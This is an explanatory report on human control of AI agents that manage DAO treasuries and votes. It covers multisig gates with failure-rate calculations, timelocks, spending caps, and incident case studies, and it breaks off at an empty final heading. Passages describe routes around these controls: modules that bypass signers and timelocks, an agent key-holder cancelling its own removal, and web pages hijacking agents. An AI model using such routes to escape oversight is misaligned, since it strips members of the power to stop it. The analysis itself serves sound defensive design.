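# Human oversight of AI agents that act for decentralised organisations

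## How a DAO decides, what AI agents do in one, and what control requires

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that keeps its money and rules in blockchain software, and whose members vote on changes to both. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain jointly, without a central owner. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that carries out its rules automatically. DAOs run trading and lending services, pay for scientific research, buy art and invest in start-ups. Ballandies, Spychiger and colleagues (2026), in *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI*, take "autonomous" to mean that members can act without asking anyone's permission. The word does not refer to artificial intelligence here.

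Some DAOs have begun to hand work to AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that choose and take actions, such as making payments or casting votes, without a human command for each one. An agent with access to a DAO's treasury, its shared funds, can lose other people's money, and an agent that votes can help change the rules. Members therefore need a way to check an agent and stop it. Whether the available methods give people usable control, or only a procedure that looks like control, depends partly on how a DAO makes decisions.

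### One decision, from proposal to execution

Uniswap lets people exchange cryptocurrencies through smart contracts, and holders of its token, UNI, vote on how it runs. In November 2025, the company Uniswap Labs and the Uniswap Foundation proposed a plan called UNIfication. According to *Uniswap community passes UNIfication proposal, 100M UNI set to be burnt* (Roy, 2025), the plan was to use protocol fees to "burn" (permanently destroy) UNI, burn another 100 million UNI from the treasury, and give Labs a growth budget of 20 million UNI a year.

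A plan of this kind begins as an improvement proposal, a text that gives the reasons for a change and specifies it exactly. Its drafter revises it in public while others criticise it. Ballandies and colleagues trace the format to Bitcoin and consider it a rudimentary way to deliberate, because a good proposal takes technical skill to write and a long time to settle. Coinspeaker's *Uniswap Approves 100M UNI Burn, Activates Fee Switch* (2025) notes that the final text of UNIfication was posted on Uniswap's forum.

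The next step was the vote. Voting at Uniswap is token-weighted, meaning that each member's vote has a weight equal to the number of tokens they hold or that other holders have delegated to them. Anyone who votes with delegated tokens is called a delegate. Holders delegate to a blockchain address, which either a person or a program can control.

When voting closed on 25 December, more than 125 million UNI had been cast in favour and 742 against, according to The Block's *Uniswap governance passes major 'UNIfication' proposal; 100 million token burn imminent* (2025). AMBCrypto puts the quorum, the minimum that must take part for a vote to count, at 40 million UNI. All these figures count tokens, so they show that nearly all the tokens cast were in favour, but not how many people voted.

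After approval, a timelock (a fixed delay before an approved transaction is executed) held the proposal for about two days. In a post that appears in The Defiant's *Uniswap Passes 'UNIfication' Fee Switch Proposal*, Uniswap's founder, Hayden Adams, wrote that the burn would then take place, the fees would be switched on, and Labs would stop charging fees on its own front end. Smart contracts can perform the burn and switch on the fees, but members depended on the company to end the front-end fees.

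A timelock's usefulness depends on what members can do while it runs. A two-day delay gives people time to read the code and object if someone has the power to cancel, but otherwise it only gives them notice.

### Binding votes and polls that people carry out

The UNIfication vote was on-chain, meaning that it took place in smart contracts containing the voting rules, so the result could lead to execution without anyone's further consent. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) describes such votes as secure and transparent but often too expensive, because each ballot is a transaction with a fee. The cheaper method is an off-chain poll on a centralised platform such as Snapshot. Only the final result goes onto the blockchain, and someone then has to carry it out. The risks listed in the paper include that a DAO may not honour the poll, that people may vote in parallel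 on several platforms, and that someone may tamper with the database.

This gap between a Snapshot poll and a payment is both useful and dangerous for the oversight of agents. The person who acts on the poll can notice that an agent has voted absurdly or that the proposal contains an error, but can also disregard what the members decided.

Some DAOs use "optimistic" governance, in which a proposal passes unless enough members object during a set period called a veto window. Ballandies and colleagues suggest this arrangement for AI agents, which would make many small decisions that people could override. They acknowledge that it lets contentious proposals pass with too little scrutiny. Agents would probably make this problem worse because they can produce proposals faster than members can read them.

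### What agents have the power to do

Agents in DAOs differ most in what they can change without a person's help.

An agent that only advises cannot change anything directly. Ballandies and colleagues describe a research system, built by Chen and colleagues, that summarises proposals and recommends a vote to each group of stakeholders. Several companies advertise similar tools. Members keep the formal power to vote, but those who follow the advice without opening the proposal give up most of that power.

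Agents that draft proposals have a little more power, since they influence what members vote on. Ao and colleagues describe agents that write governance proposals and submit them on-chain. Ballandies and colleagues cite this research as shortening preparation, but name no DAO that relies on it.

Voting agents already exist as products. On the UOMI Network, by the same account, agents cast votes for token holders under rules fixed on-chain beforehand. Spending agents are the most established. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Olas, a platform for running agents, has more than 4,000 of them deployed on at least eight blockchains, and that they execute transactions through a Gnosis Safe, a wallet that can require several keys to sign. Software can hold a key, so requiring several keys does not guarantee that several people sign. The paper describes the Safe as the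 means by which agents act and does not present it as a point where humans approve transactions. One project, Ailve DAO, combines these powers in an agent that manages proposals, votes on them and pays out funds. Balietti and colleagues call it an attempt, which seems accurate because it has no reported results.

Few blockchain projects with AI-related tokens describe agents that take part in governance. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 855 such projects, using data up to 1 September 2026. Of the 750 with a usable description, 91 mentioned governance, and 44 of those named an agent in the same sentence. Of these 44, 23 only gave voting rights to token holders, 11 described rules for agents, and ten described agents that take part in governance. The ten included Governatooorr, a voting delegate built on Olas, and ai16z, a venture fund organised as an agent-led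 DAO. Excluding Internet Computer, a general-purpose blockchain, the other nine had a combined market value of $50 million, about 0.3% of the value of all the classified projects. The researchers also looked for agents that monitor whether a DAO carries out its decisions, and found no project that reported one in production.

The count may be too high because it relies on projects' descriptions of themselves, and a project may claim an agent that hardly ever votes. It also omits any DAO that uses an agent with no token of its own. Still, agents that govern are rare, so much of the evidence about overseeing them has to come from related cases.

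An agent's power is also distinct from its autonomy. Xia and colleagues grade agents as assistive, semi-automatic or automatic, and represent the limits on them as a permission policy, a function

P(a, t, s) → {allow, deny},

where a is the agent, t the transaction it wants to make, and s the current state of the blockchain. Because the answer depends on s, a DAO can let the same agent pay freely below a spending limit and cut off its access on a set date. A requirement for human signatures fits the same form: the function returns "deny" until the signatures are there.

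### Three mechanisms

A multisig gate allows an agent's transaction to take effect only when at least k of n named signers, who hold the keys, approve it. With k = 3 and n = 5, any three of the five signers can release a payment. How well this protects the treasury depends on how often the signers make the same mistake. The gate applies to each transaction separately, before the money moves.

Under scheduled review, the DAO gives the agent or its operator a mandate with a written purpose, a set of powers and a term. At fixed dates, members examine the record and renew, change or end the mandate. A review can catch a pattern that isn't visible in any single payment, but it happens after the money is spent, and it needs members to take part, which few do.

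In the remaining mechanism, each member has a personal AI agent that votes according to that member's stated or inferred preferences. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has proposed a version of this. Balietti and colleagues see such agents as a cure for low participation because software is always available to vote. The agents would themselves need oversight, however, because, as Balietti and colleagues also warn, an agent confined to one DAO may miss changes in the wider world that would have changed its owner's mind.

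### What counts as control

The most developed account of human control over machines comes from philosophers in the debate on autonomous weapons, where states and campaigners demanded "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it was. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) observed that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on is in the loop but controls very little. Drawing on theories of moral responsibility, they set out two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

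They call the first condition tracking. A system must respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so that it would have acted differently if either had been different. Their best illustration is an image classifier that seemed to separate wolves from huskies perfectly. It had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A good record therefore does not establish tracking. Signers who have approved a hundred sound payments may have read every one or approved whatever the agent sent, and their record would look the same either way until a bad payment arrived.

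The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's weaknesses but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Each group has acted reasonably, but nobody is in control because no one person meets both parts of the condition. The same gap can easily arise around a treasury if a developer knows how the agent fails and counts on the signers to catch it, while the signers take their duty seriously but cannot read the transaction.

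These conditions are abstract, and *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, a later attempt to turn them into working rules, argues that the concept gives too little explicit guidance for practice. For DAOs, the conditions can be put as two questions. Does a person have the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, and does someone identifiable answer for it? Information, competence and authority come from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's objections to relying on mere presence, and answerability comes from tracing. Time matters because, as *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points out, people cannot supervise effectively when systems act at a pace and scale far beyond them. Answerability is not enough without the other requirements, since *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*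 describes controllers who remain legally liable for a system they can no longer steer.

People in the weapons debate disagree about whether a person must approve every action. Peter Asaro held that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, but Mark Roorda argued that careful planning beforehand can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance, but doubt that a commander who follows the official procedure will necessarily understand the weapon. A multisig gate is close to Asaro's position and a mandate with a spending limit is close to Roorda's, and the test does not favour either in advance.

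They also catch different failures. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between reasons close to an action, such as the intention to send this draft, and more distant ones, such as a long-term plan. A system can follow the close reasons perfectly and still fail the distant ones. Suppose an agent makes two hundred grants in a year, each of which a signer would defend, and together they empty a fund meant to last five years. The gate has worked every time, and only someone who looks at the whole record will see the problem.

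### A crowd as overseer

Token holders govern a DAO, whereas an army has a commander whom investigators can find. The first difficulty in a DAO is therefore deciding whose reasons an AI agent should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave that choice open because it is a question of values. In a DAO, the choice is made through software that weights votes by the number of tokens each voter holds. For example, Uniswap's UNIfication proposal took a share of trading fees from the people who supply tokens for trading, and suppliers who held no UNI could not vote on it.

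A DAO's voters also change, because its tokens are for sale. Balietti and colleagues cite a preliminary study that found some voters held tokens only for the duration of a single proposal. They point out that a trader could even bet on a fall in the token's price and then vote for a proposal that would cause it. The members who review an agent's mandate after six months may therefore not be the ones who granted it, and they may want different things from the agent.

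Voting power in DAOs is very uneven. In an analysis of 342 DAOs by Cong and colleagues, reported by Balietti and colleagues, voters who each cast more than 5% of the votes on a proposal controlled 76.2% of the voting power. By the test above, this concentration is partly useful, because large holders have more reason than small ones to study what an agent does, and enough votes to stop it. Anyone can see on the blockchain which address voted and where the money went, so information is the condition that a DAO meets most easily. But the blockchain does not show who controls an address, or whether one person controls ten of them, so voters often cannot be identified. Balietti and colleagues judge that accountability becomes nearly impossible when anonymous participants have money at stake.

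Ballandies and colleagues insist that people must remain able to "pull the plug" on automated systems in a DAO, but concede that it is unclear how to guarantee this in practice. The most direct attempt is to take that power from the members as a whole and give it to a few people whom they can name.

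## How a multisig gate is built around an AI agent

The usual tool for this is a multisig wallet such as Safe, which Olas's agents already act through. Whoever has the private key to an ordinary blockchain account controls it, but a Safe account has no private key because it is a smart contract. The contract stores the blockchain addresses of its owners, who are the gate's n signers, and a threshold, which is k.

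Safe's *Human approval for AI agent actions* recommends a threshold of two out of three, three out of five or five out of seven, with the agent holding one of the keys. It also recommends having more signers than the threshold requires, so that one lost key does not freeze the account. The simplest alternative is to give the agent the only key. Safe's *Basic setup to equip your AI agent with a Smart Account* discourages this but notes that many projects do it anyway.

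### The path of a payment

Suppose an agent holds one of five keys to an account that requires three signatures, and wants to pay a software auditor $20,000. It writes a transaction specifying the recipient, the amount and any function to call. It then computes a hash of these details, a short string that changes if any of them changes, and signs the hash. Finally, it sends the transaction and its signature to a queue, where the human signers can see them in Safe's app.

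The signers review the payment and click to sign it. They are signing a hash, which nobody can read, so they rely on the app to show them what it represents. If they do nothing, the payment stays pending.

The agent has supplied the first signature, so two human signatures complete the set. When someone submits the transaction, the account's contract recomputes the hash, checks that each signer is a current owner, and validates and counts the signatures, according to Safe's documentation. If any check fails, the payment does not go through.

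A DAO can add its own rules in a guard, a contract that inspects a transaction before and after it executes. A guard could block any payment to an address not on an approved list. Safe warns that a faulty guard can block every transaction and lock up the funds.

Guards check a payment when someone tries to execute it, after people have spent time reviewing it. Fireblocks, a company that provides wallets to businesses, checks each payment against a spending limit and a list of approved vendors before signing it. Fireblocks keeps the key, so the agent must ask it to sign every payment. The agent enforces no limit of its own, which is sensible, because someone who tricked it into making a payment could also trick it into ignoring a limit. But a DAO that uses such a service has to trust the company.

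The last step before execution is the timelock, which a basic Safe account does not have. *Timelock Guard* (Cuesta Cañada, 2026) describes one that engineers at Optimism, a blockchain network built on Ethereum, wrote as a guard. Once a payment has its k signatures, the signers schedule it. The contract displays the payment's full details and blocks it until the delay is over. A current owner must then start the execution, so stolen signatures alone are not enough to make the payment.

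During the delay, one signature is initially enough to cancel the payment. The number needed rises by one after each consecutive cancellation and returns to one when a payment goes through, so a thief with one stolen key cannot block the account forever. It never exceeds the lower of k and n − k + 1. n − k + 1 is the number of signers who could block a payment anyway by refusing to sign.

An agent that holds a key counts as an owner, so under this rule it could cancel one transaction by itself, even the one that would remove it from the list of owners. The signers would then have to schedule the removal again and wait out a second delay. A DAO can avoid this by leaving the agent off the list and having a person enter its proposals.

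### How often a bad payment passes

A gate's protection depends on the signers' false approval rate, q, which is the probability that a signer approves a payment that should have been refused. If all n signers have the same q and make their mistakes independently, a bad payment passes a k-of-n gate with probability

F = Σ (from i = k to n) C(n, i) qⁱ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i signers from n. Each term is the probability that exactly i signers approve, and the sum covers every case in which at least k do.

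If three of five human signers must approve, and each has an error rate q of 0.3, the probability that exactly three wrongly approve is 10 × 0.027 × 0.49, or about 0.13. Four do so with probability 0.03 and all five with probability 0.002, so the gate's error rate F is about 0.16, roughly half that of a single signer. If q is 0.5, F is also 0.5, and the additional signers provide no benefit. If q is 0.9, F is 0.99. When q is above 0.5, the gate is worse than a single signer because a majority of careless reviewers is more likely to be wrong than any one of them.

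These figures assume that people hold all five keys. If an agent holds one of the n keys, it has already signed the bad payment it proposed, so the payment needs only k − 1 signatures from the n − 1 human keyholders. This has a large effect on Safe's recommended thresholds.

| Arrangement | Human approvals needed | q = 0.1 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human signer | 1 of 1 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.900 |
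| 3-of-5, all human | 3 of 5 | 0.009 | 0.163 | 0.500 | 0.991 |
| 2-of-3, agent holds a key | 1 of 2 | 0.190 | 0.510 | 0.750 | 0.990 |
| 3-of-5, agent holds a key | 2 of 4 | 0.052 | 0.348 | 0.688 | 0.996 |
| 5-of-7, agent holds a key | 4 of 6 | 0.001 | 0.070 | 0.344 | 0.984 |

The two-of-three arrangement is worse than a single human reviewer at every error rate q between 0 and 1, because a bad payment passes if either of two people approves it. Three-of-five is better than a single reviewer only when q is below about 0.23. Five-of-seven is better up to about 0.65, so it is the only one of the three that still helps when signers are often careless.

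A higher threshold also stops more good payments. If each person is unavailable one time in five, the four-of-six gate will lack enough approvals about 10% of the time, and the two-of-four gate about 3%. The studies of human reviewers discussed later bear on the value of q in practice.

Using agents as reviewers can remove people from the gate altogether. Safe's *Multi-Agent Setup* describes an account with two agents and two people as signers and a threshold of two. One agent proposes a payment, and the other signs and executes it. The sample code has only a comment where the second agent might check the payment. *AI-Governed Agent Architecture for Web-Trustworthy Tokenization of Alternative Assets* (Borjigin, Zhou and He, 2025) assigns more of the review to agents. In its design for issuing tokens backed by assets such as property, separate agents verify the asset, value it and check legal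 compliance before any token is issued, and another agent supervises them all. The paper's evidence is a case study and a qualitative evaluation, which cannot show how often the agents would make the same mistake. Agents built on the same language model may well be fooled by the same trick.

Human signers can make the same mistake too. Suppose all five look only at one screen, which shows a bad payment as a good one with probability q. They then all approve or all refuse, so F = q for any n and k. If they rely on the shared screen only half the time and judge independently otherwise, an all-human three-of-five gate with q = 0.1 still lets through 5.4% of bad payments, compared with 0.9% if they always judge independently. This weakness was behind the losses at Radiant Capital and Bybit. Extra signers help only if they check in different ways, for example if one decodes the transaction on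 a separate device and another calls the auditor to confirm the address.

### The hours that review takes

Carefully reviewing an agent's transactions can take a lot of time. If an agent makes 400 payments a day, and each needs three signatures that take two minutes apiece, signing takes 40 hours a day. Split among five people, that is eight hours each, seven days a week. If the agent supplies one of the three signatures, the human signers still need almost 27 hours a day in total.

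Signers could get through the queue in under three and a half hours by spending ten seconds on each signature, but nobody can check much in ten seconds, so q would probably rise. The workload and the false approval rate should therefore be treated together.

Spending limits reduce the load by letting small payments through without signatures. If 380 of the 400 payments fall below the limit, the remaining 20 take two signer-hours a day, which a group of volunteers might manage. The recommended "Guard Mode" in MetaMask, another wallet, similarly requires the owner's approval only when an agent's transaction falls outside a set policy.

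*AI agent with a spending limit for a treasury*, a guide from Safe, shows DAOs how to give an agent an allowance in a specific token, either once or with a reset after a fixed interval. The sample code sets the limit at 1 USDC (a token meant to be worth one dollar) a day, but the explanation below it says 10. This error is harmless, but signers who approve a limit based on its description could miss a similar mismatch involving much more money.

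The gate needs a cumulative cap as well as a limit on each payment. An agent that may spend up to $100 at a time can make 400 payments and lose $40,000 in a day without a single signature, either because someone has manipulated it or because it repeats a mistake. A cap of $2,000 a day would stop it after 20 payments of $100. The DAO could still lose $60,000 in a month if nobody noticed, so the cap also determines how much it can lose between checks of its accounts.

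Gnosis Guild, a group of developers, makes Zodiac, a set of add-ons for Safe accounts. The group's *Allowances* describes a spending cap as a balance that refills by r at each interval until it reaches a maximum M. The most an agent can spend over m refills is therefore M + mr. If r is $2,000 a day and M is $14,000, an agent that has spent nothing for a week can spend $14,000 in an afternoon.

Safe's allowances also apply to each token separately, so an agent with allowances in ten tokens has ten budgets. Gnosis Guild's version can convert them into a single dollar budget, though this depends on accurate price data. It can also limit how many times an agent calls a function, which stops the agent from making a large number of tiny payments.

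### The route around the signers

These allowances work through modules, which are contracts that can make payments from a Safe account without the owners' signatures. This makes them useful, but it also lets them bypass most of the safeguards described so far. Guards do not check payments made by modules, as Safe notes in a tutorial, and *Safer Safes*, the specification of Optimism's timelock, excludes these payments from the delay. Even if an account has a threshold of three, a strict guard and a two-day timelock, a module's payments are limited only by the module's own rules.

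Those rules can be precise. According to Zodiac, its Roles Modifier, a module that gives an address a restricted role, can limit the contracts the address may use, the functions it may call and the values it may enter. An agent could be allowed to pay three listed suppliers and do nothing else. But a malicious module can take over the entire account, and one written in good faith can have flaws. In June 2026, Safe published *Zodiac Module Vulnerability*, a notice about a flaw in certain versions of the Roles Modifier and of the Delay Modifier, a related add-on. The notice recommended removing the affected module, which requires the usual k signatures. A DAO that uses spending limits to avoid asking its signers to approve every payment therefore still needs to be able to reach them quickly.

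### Approval or veto

Even when the signers are willing, the gate slows an agent down. Safe estimates that collecting approvals can take minutes or hours, and a timelock delays every payment by its full length. At 400 payments a day, a two-day delay would leave 800 waiting at any time, and anyone looking for a bad payment would have to search through them. The auditor can wait two days for $20,000, but that is too long for a trading agent because the price will have moved.

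Ballandies and colleagues suggest a veto window for agents' small decisions because it avoids the wait for signatures. The Delay Modifier implements one for Safe accounts. According to Gnosis Guild, an agent's transaction enters a queue through a module, and anyone can execute it after a cooldown period. The modifier's owner can skip the transaction before the cooldown ends.

On paper, a veto is far safer than approval if one objection is enough. When five people all examine a payment and each has a q of 0.3, a bad payment survives only if all five miss it, which has a probability of 0.3⁵, or about 0.002, compared with 0.16 for the three-of-five gate. But this assumes that they all look. If each examines the payment with probability a, the probability that nobody objects is

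(1 − a(1 − q))ⁿ.

With a = 0.1, this comes to 0.70. People who are busy or asleep delay a payment under an approval rule but let it through under a veto rule. A veto window therefore suits small payments under a cumulative cap, which limits the loss from missed errors. Large, irreversible payments should require approval.

The number of signers needed to block a transaction also matters. If the Safe account owns its own Delay Modifier, skipping a payment is an ordinary Safe transaction, so k signers must approve it before the cooldown ends. Optimism's timelock is much easier to use in an emergency because it lets one signer cancel at first.

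That timelock combines the two methods, since signers approve a payment and then have time to cancel it. The second look helps less if the same people use the same screen, because whatever fooled them the first time will probably fool them again. It helps more against stolen keys, since the real owners may notice a payment they never signed. Cuesta Cañada believes that a timelock would probably have prevented a hack like the one at Bybit, which is plausible if somebody had been reading the scheduled transactions independently.

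### Buterin's rule for his own agent

*My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (Buterin, 2026) describes how Vitalik Buterin chooses between requiring approval and letting agents act freely on his own computer. He was alarmed by OpenClaw, a popular program for running agents. Critics had reported that its agents could change critical settings without asking a human, and that a malicious web page could take control of them.

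Buterin wrote a small program that controls his agent's access to his email and Signal accounts. The agent can read messages and write to Buterin himself, but he must confirm any message to someone else in a window that the program opens. He tested this by asking for a scam email. The language model refused the first time, and the second time it prepared the email with a warning to reconsider. Buterin still wants human confirmation because he expects more sophisticated attacks.

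He recommends the same arrangement for money but does not report having built it. He has advised developers who connect agents to Ethereum wallets to require human confirmation for spending above perhaps $100 a day, and to restrict the number of transactions, their amounts and the data attached to them. Blockchain transactions are public, so a manipulated agent could use them to leak its owner's private information without stealing any money.

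Buterin's general rule is that a risky action should need approval from both the human and the language model. The human could override the model only after a time delay or with much more effort. He hopes that people and models fail in different ways. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that both approve a bad action is q_h × q_m, where q_h and q_m are the false approval rates of the human and the model. Rates of 0.3 and 0.2 would give 0.06. The model's approval adds no protection if an attacker has tricked that same model into proposing the payment, because q_m is then 1 and only the human can stop it. The checking model should therefore be separate from the agent and should not read the same messages.

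The arrangement suits Buterin because he owns the money, understands the software and bears the loss if he approves something carelessly. But in a DAO, the signers decide about money that belongs to the whole organisation.

### Who appoints the signers

A multisig gate gives power to the signers, and members control it only as far as the rules for appointing and removing signers allow. On a standard Safe account, the threshold number of current owners must approve adding or removing an owner. Members can vote to dismiss a signer who approves everything the agent sends, but the signers themselves have to carry out the dismissal unless the DAO has arranged otherwise.

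Much can depend on these people. In *Access Control and Roles*, the finance project Spectra calls the signers of its vaults "DAO-designated admins". They set up each vault, and appoint and dismiss the curators, guardians and accountants who have narrower powers over it. A vote to designate the admins would give members a say at the start, but members would also need a way to remove admins they no longer wanted.

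One way to let members replace signers is to enable a module that carries out the results of members' votes. But k signers can disable a module, so they could block a dismissal unless it took effect before they acted or other rules prevented them.

Optimism's software deals with a different problem, signers who have disappeared. The account names a fallback owner in advance, who can challenge the signers to show that they are still active. If they do not respond within a set period, the fallback owner takes sole control. A DAO could choose a fallback owner that answers to its members, but signers who are active and disobey the members can cancel the challenge. Ballandies and colleagues' doubt about guaranteeing the power to "pull the plug" is well founded, because the account's software can shut an agent out at once but does not ensure that the people who can give that command will do what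 the members want.

Members keep more power if they vote on the rules themselves. The members of ENS, a DAO that runs a naming system for Ethereum addresses, did this for their endowment, which a firm called karpatkey manages. Under the proposal *Roles Modifier V2 Migration & Updates to Endowment Permissions*, which members passed, karpatkey could execute only the kinds of transactions on a list they had approved. It could sell any of 16 tokens, for example, but buy only seven. Karpatkey is not an AI agent, but the same permissions could bind one.

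Members who want to use this power have to understand the list. The proposal invited those "with the necessary technical expertise" to examine it, and offered a test account and a page that showed the old and new permissions side by side. It also left the previous version of the Roles Modifier active to avoid disruption, and promised a later vote to disable it. That step was included in the eighth update to the firm's permissions, which coltron.eth presented as routine in *Endowment permissions to karpatkey*.

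## Incident reports: approvals that did not prevent losses

DAOs and cryptocurrency companies used multisig gates before AI agents began to make payments, and their reports of thefts and mistakes are some of the best evidence of how these gates fail. A single key may be enough to move the money, so that there is no real gate. The signers may see false or unreadable information. Or they may have the information they need and not use it. Each failure calls for a different remedy, so a DAO needs to know which one it faces.

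### Radiant Capital

Radiant Capital was a DAO that ran a lending service on several blockchains. On 16 October 2024, thieves took more than $50 million from it. Halborn, a security company, estimates the loss at $53 million and notes that Radiant's approval process required signatures from only three of eleven signers.

The three signers were developers whom Radiant had long trusted. They worked in different places and used hardware wallets, small devices that store keys away from the computer. According to The Record's *Crypto platform Radiant Capital says $50 million in digital coins stolen*, Radiant said that malware had made the developers' devices display legitimate transaction data while they signed something else.

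The theft happened during a routine adjustment to the rewards Radiant paid out. CryptoSlate's *Radiant Capital teams with US law enforcement after $50M DeFi hack* reported that Radiant's checks, including a manual review and simulations, found nothing suspicious. A simulation predicts the effects of the transaction it is given, so it can't help if a developer's device then signs a different one. The transactions the developers actually signed gave the thieves control of the lending pools.

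Safe, whose wallet Radiant used, denied that anyone had compromised its interface and blamed "a blind signing error". Blind signing means approving a transaction on a hardware wallet that does not show the transaction's contents in a readable form. The two explanations are compatible, because the developers' screens showed false data and apparently nobody decoded the transaction anywhere else. The signers therefore had no usable information when they approved it. The only warnings were minor glitches and error messages, which looked like the failed transactions that signers sometimes see.

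Afterwards, Radiant cut the number of signers to seven and raised the threshold to four. If malware had an independent 10% chance of infecting each signer's device, then by the k-of-n formula thieves would have a 9% chance of controlling at least three of eleven devices, but only a 0.3% chance of controlling at least four of seven. Radiant also introduced a delay of at least 72 hours for contract updates and ownership transfers. It advised other projects to check transactions on a separate device and to treat error messages as a reason for an audit. The advice about error messages is easy to follow and might have prevented the theft, since the glitches were the only sign of trouble that the developers could see.

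Members then had to decide whom to repay. Under Radiant Capital's *Remediation Plan*, the DAO would settle claims of $10 to $1,000 early at a 30% discount. These claims covered 95% of affected users but only 2% of the loss. The plan excluded people whose wallets the thieves had drained through unlimited spending permissions. They received no compensation, partly because too few members voted on a separate proposal about their losses for it to reach quorum. The DAO began to wind down on 1 June 2026, having recovered none of the stolen money, according to BeInCrypto's *Radiant Capital Ends DAO Operations 18 Months After $50 Million Exploit* (2026).

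### Bybit

Bybit is a cryptocurrency exchange run by a company, not a DAO, but it also kept funds in Safe accounts. On 21 February 2025, its chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives had to approve a transfer from one of its accounts to another. According to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, Zhou was at home in Singapore when he approved what looked like a routine transaction. Half an hour later, his chief financial officer called to tell him that all the ether was gone. Hackers whom the FBI linked to the North Korean government had taken $1.5 billion.

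The hackers had got in through the computer of a developer at Safe. Bybit (2025) said that outside investigators had found no sign of a breach in its own systems. Safe's wallet team said that external researchers had found no vulnerability in its smart contracts or source code (Safe Ecosystem Foundation, 2025). Both companies had reputations to protect, but they agreed on how the hackers got in. By their accounts, the signers' systems and the contract were sound, yet the money was still stolen. All three executives relied on the same supplier's web page, so their three signatures gave little more protection than one.

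The Bybit signers could also have checked the transaction on a second screen. Zhou admitted that he had not fully verified it on his Ledger hardware wallet, according to Blockworks' *Profiting from disaster*. An analyst quoted in Communications of the ACM similarly said that the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the device. The loss was therefore partly a failure to use available information, but the value of that information depends on whether a busy executive could have understood it. Blind signing is common because hardware wallets often show data that only a specialist can interpret. The security researcher Taylor Monahan called the attack predictable for that reason.

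Bybit had also missed an earlier chance to reduce the risk. CSIS's *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation* notes, citing the New York Times, that the exchange kept using Safe although it knew the software was incompatible with another of its security services. Zhou later said that he should have given this area more attention. Charles Guillemet, an executive at Ledger, argued that Safe suited hobbyists better than exchanges holding billions, but Ledger sells a competing product and made the device on which Zhou gave his approval.

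Bybit moved most of its remaining funds out of Safe the same day and began looking at alternatives. Safe rebuilt its infrastructure, replaced all its credentials and promised to lead an effort to make transactions easier to verify. Meanwhile, it told users to be extremely careful when signing, so they still had to catch bad transactions themselves, which three executives had just failed to do.

A timelock might not have prevented the loss. Bybit raised the alarm because its ether had disappeared, and with a timelock the ether would not have disappeared until the delay was over.

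The exchange survived by borrowing from other firms and drawing on its reserves, and Zhou said it processed every withdrawal within 12 hours. Radiant lost about a thirtieth as much and had to close its DAO. A DAO whose treasury is its only reserve may not survive an error by its signers.

### Moonwell and Inverse Finance

In February 2026, a faulty change to Moonwell, a lending service, passed human review without anyone deceiving the reviewers. The change made Moonwell's software value cbETH, a token worth around $2,200, at $1.12. According to Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, a Moonwell contributor submitted the code with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. The model controlled no funds, but the case resembles an agent submitting a proposal for multisig approval, because a machine helped prepare something that people then had to check.

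The wrong price came from a misconfigured oracle, a program that supplies outside data to smart contracts. On a lending service, borrowers put up tokens as collateral. If the collateral becomes worth too little, someone else can repay the debt and take the collateral, which is called liquidation. With cbETH priced at $1.12, loans backed by it looked unsafe. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* describes how bots and people rushed to profit from the error. They took 1,096 cbETH and left Moonwell with $1.78 million in debts that the collateral no longer covered.

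The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell sets out $2.68M cbETH liquidation compensation framework* (2026) reports that about 181 borrowers also lost $2.68 million, an average of almost $15,000 each, in liquidations that it links to MIP-X43, a Moonwell governance proposal. Moonwell calculated each borrower's loss as the cbETH that liquidators seized minus the debt they repaid.

Moonwell's oracle price was wrong by a factor of almost 2,000, so anyone who compared it with the market would have noticed. The error may not have been obvious from the code, because an oracle produces a price only when it runs. But a reviewer could have run the new code on a copy of the blockchain and checked the price. This makes Moonwell the clearest example here of a check that failed because nobody used information they could have obtained.

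Moonwell's process for checking prices was evidently weak, whoever wrote the code, so the AI model does not fully explain the loss. Moonwell had already lost almost $3.7 million in November 2025 because of a wrong price for a different token, and Protos counts three oracle failures in six months, with more than $7 million in bad debt. An AI model that produces code faster puts more strain on such a process, because people have more to check.

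Inverse Finance, a DAO that runs a lending service, made a similar mistake. Its software used the wrong number of decimal places for WBTC, a token that tracks bitcoin, and understated the token's value by a factor of ten billion. The DAO acknowledged in *Fix WBTC FiRM Price Feed and Return Whitehatted Funds* that the error got through despite a "proof-of-review" process and careful work by its contributors. "Whitehatted" funds are those that a well-meaning hacker removes to keep them safe.

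Inverse Finance planned to add automatic sanity checks to its reviews and to test some types of proposal on a copy of the blockchain. In the long term, it wanted people to intervene as little as possible in setting critical values. This is reasonable for values that software can compare with an outside source. A program can reject a price that is a thousand times too low, however many proposals it has already checked. But it can't tell whether members would want a payment with the right amount and address. If software checked the figures in an agent's transactions first, signers would have more time to consider whether each payment was a good use of the DAO's money.

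### Drift and Kelp DAO

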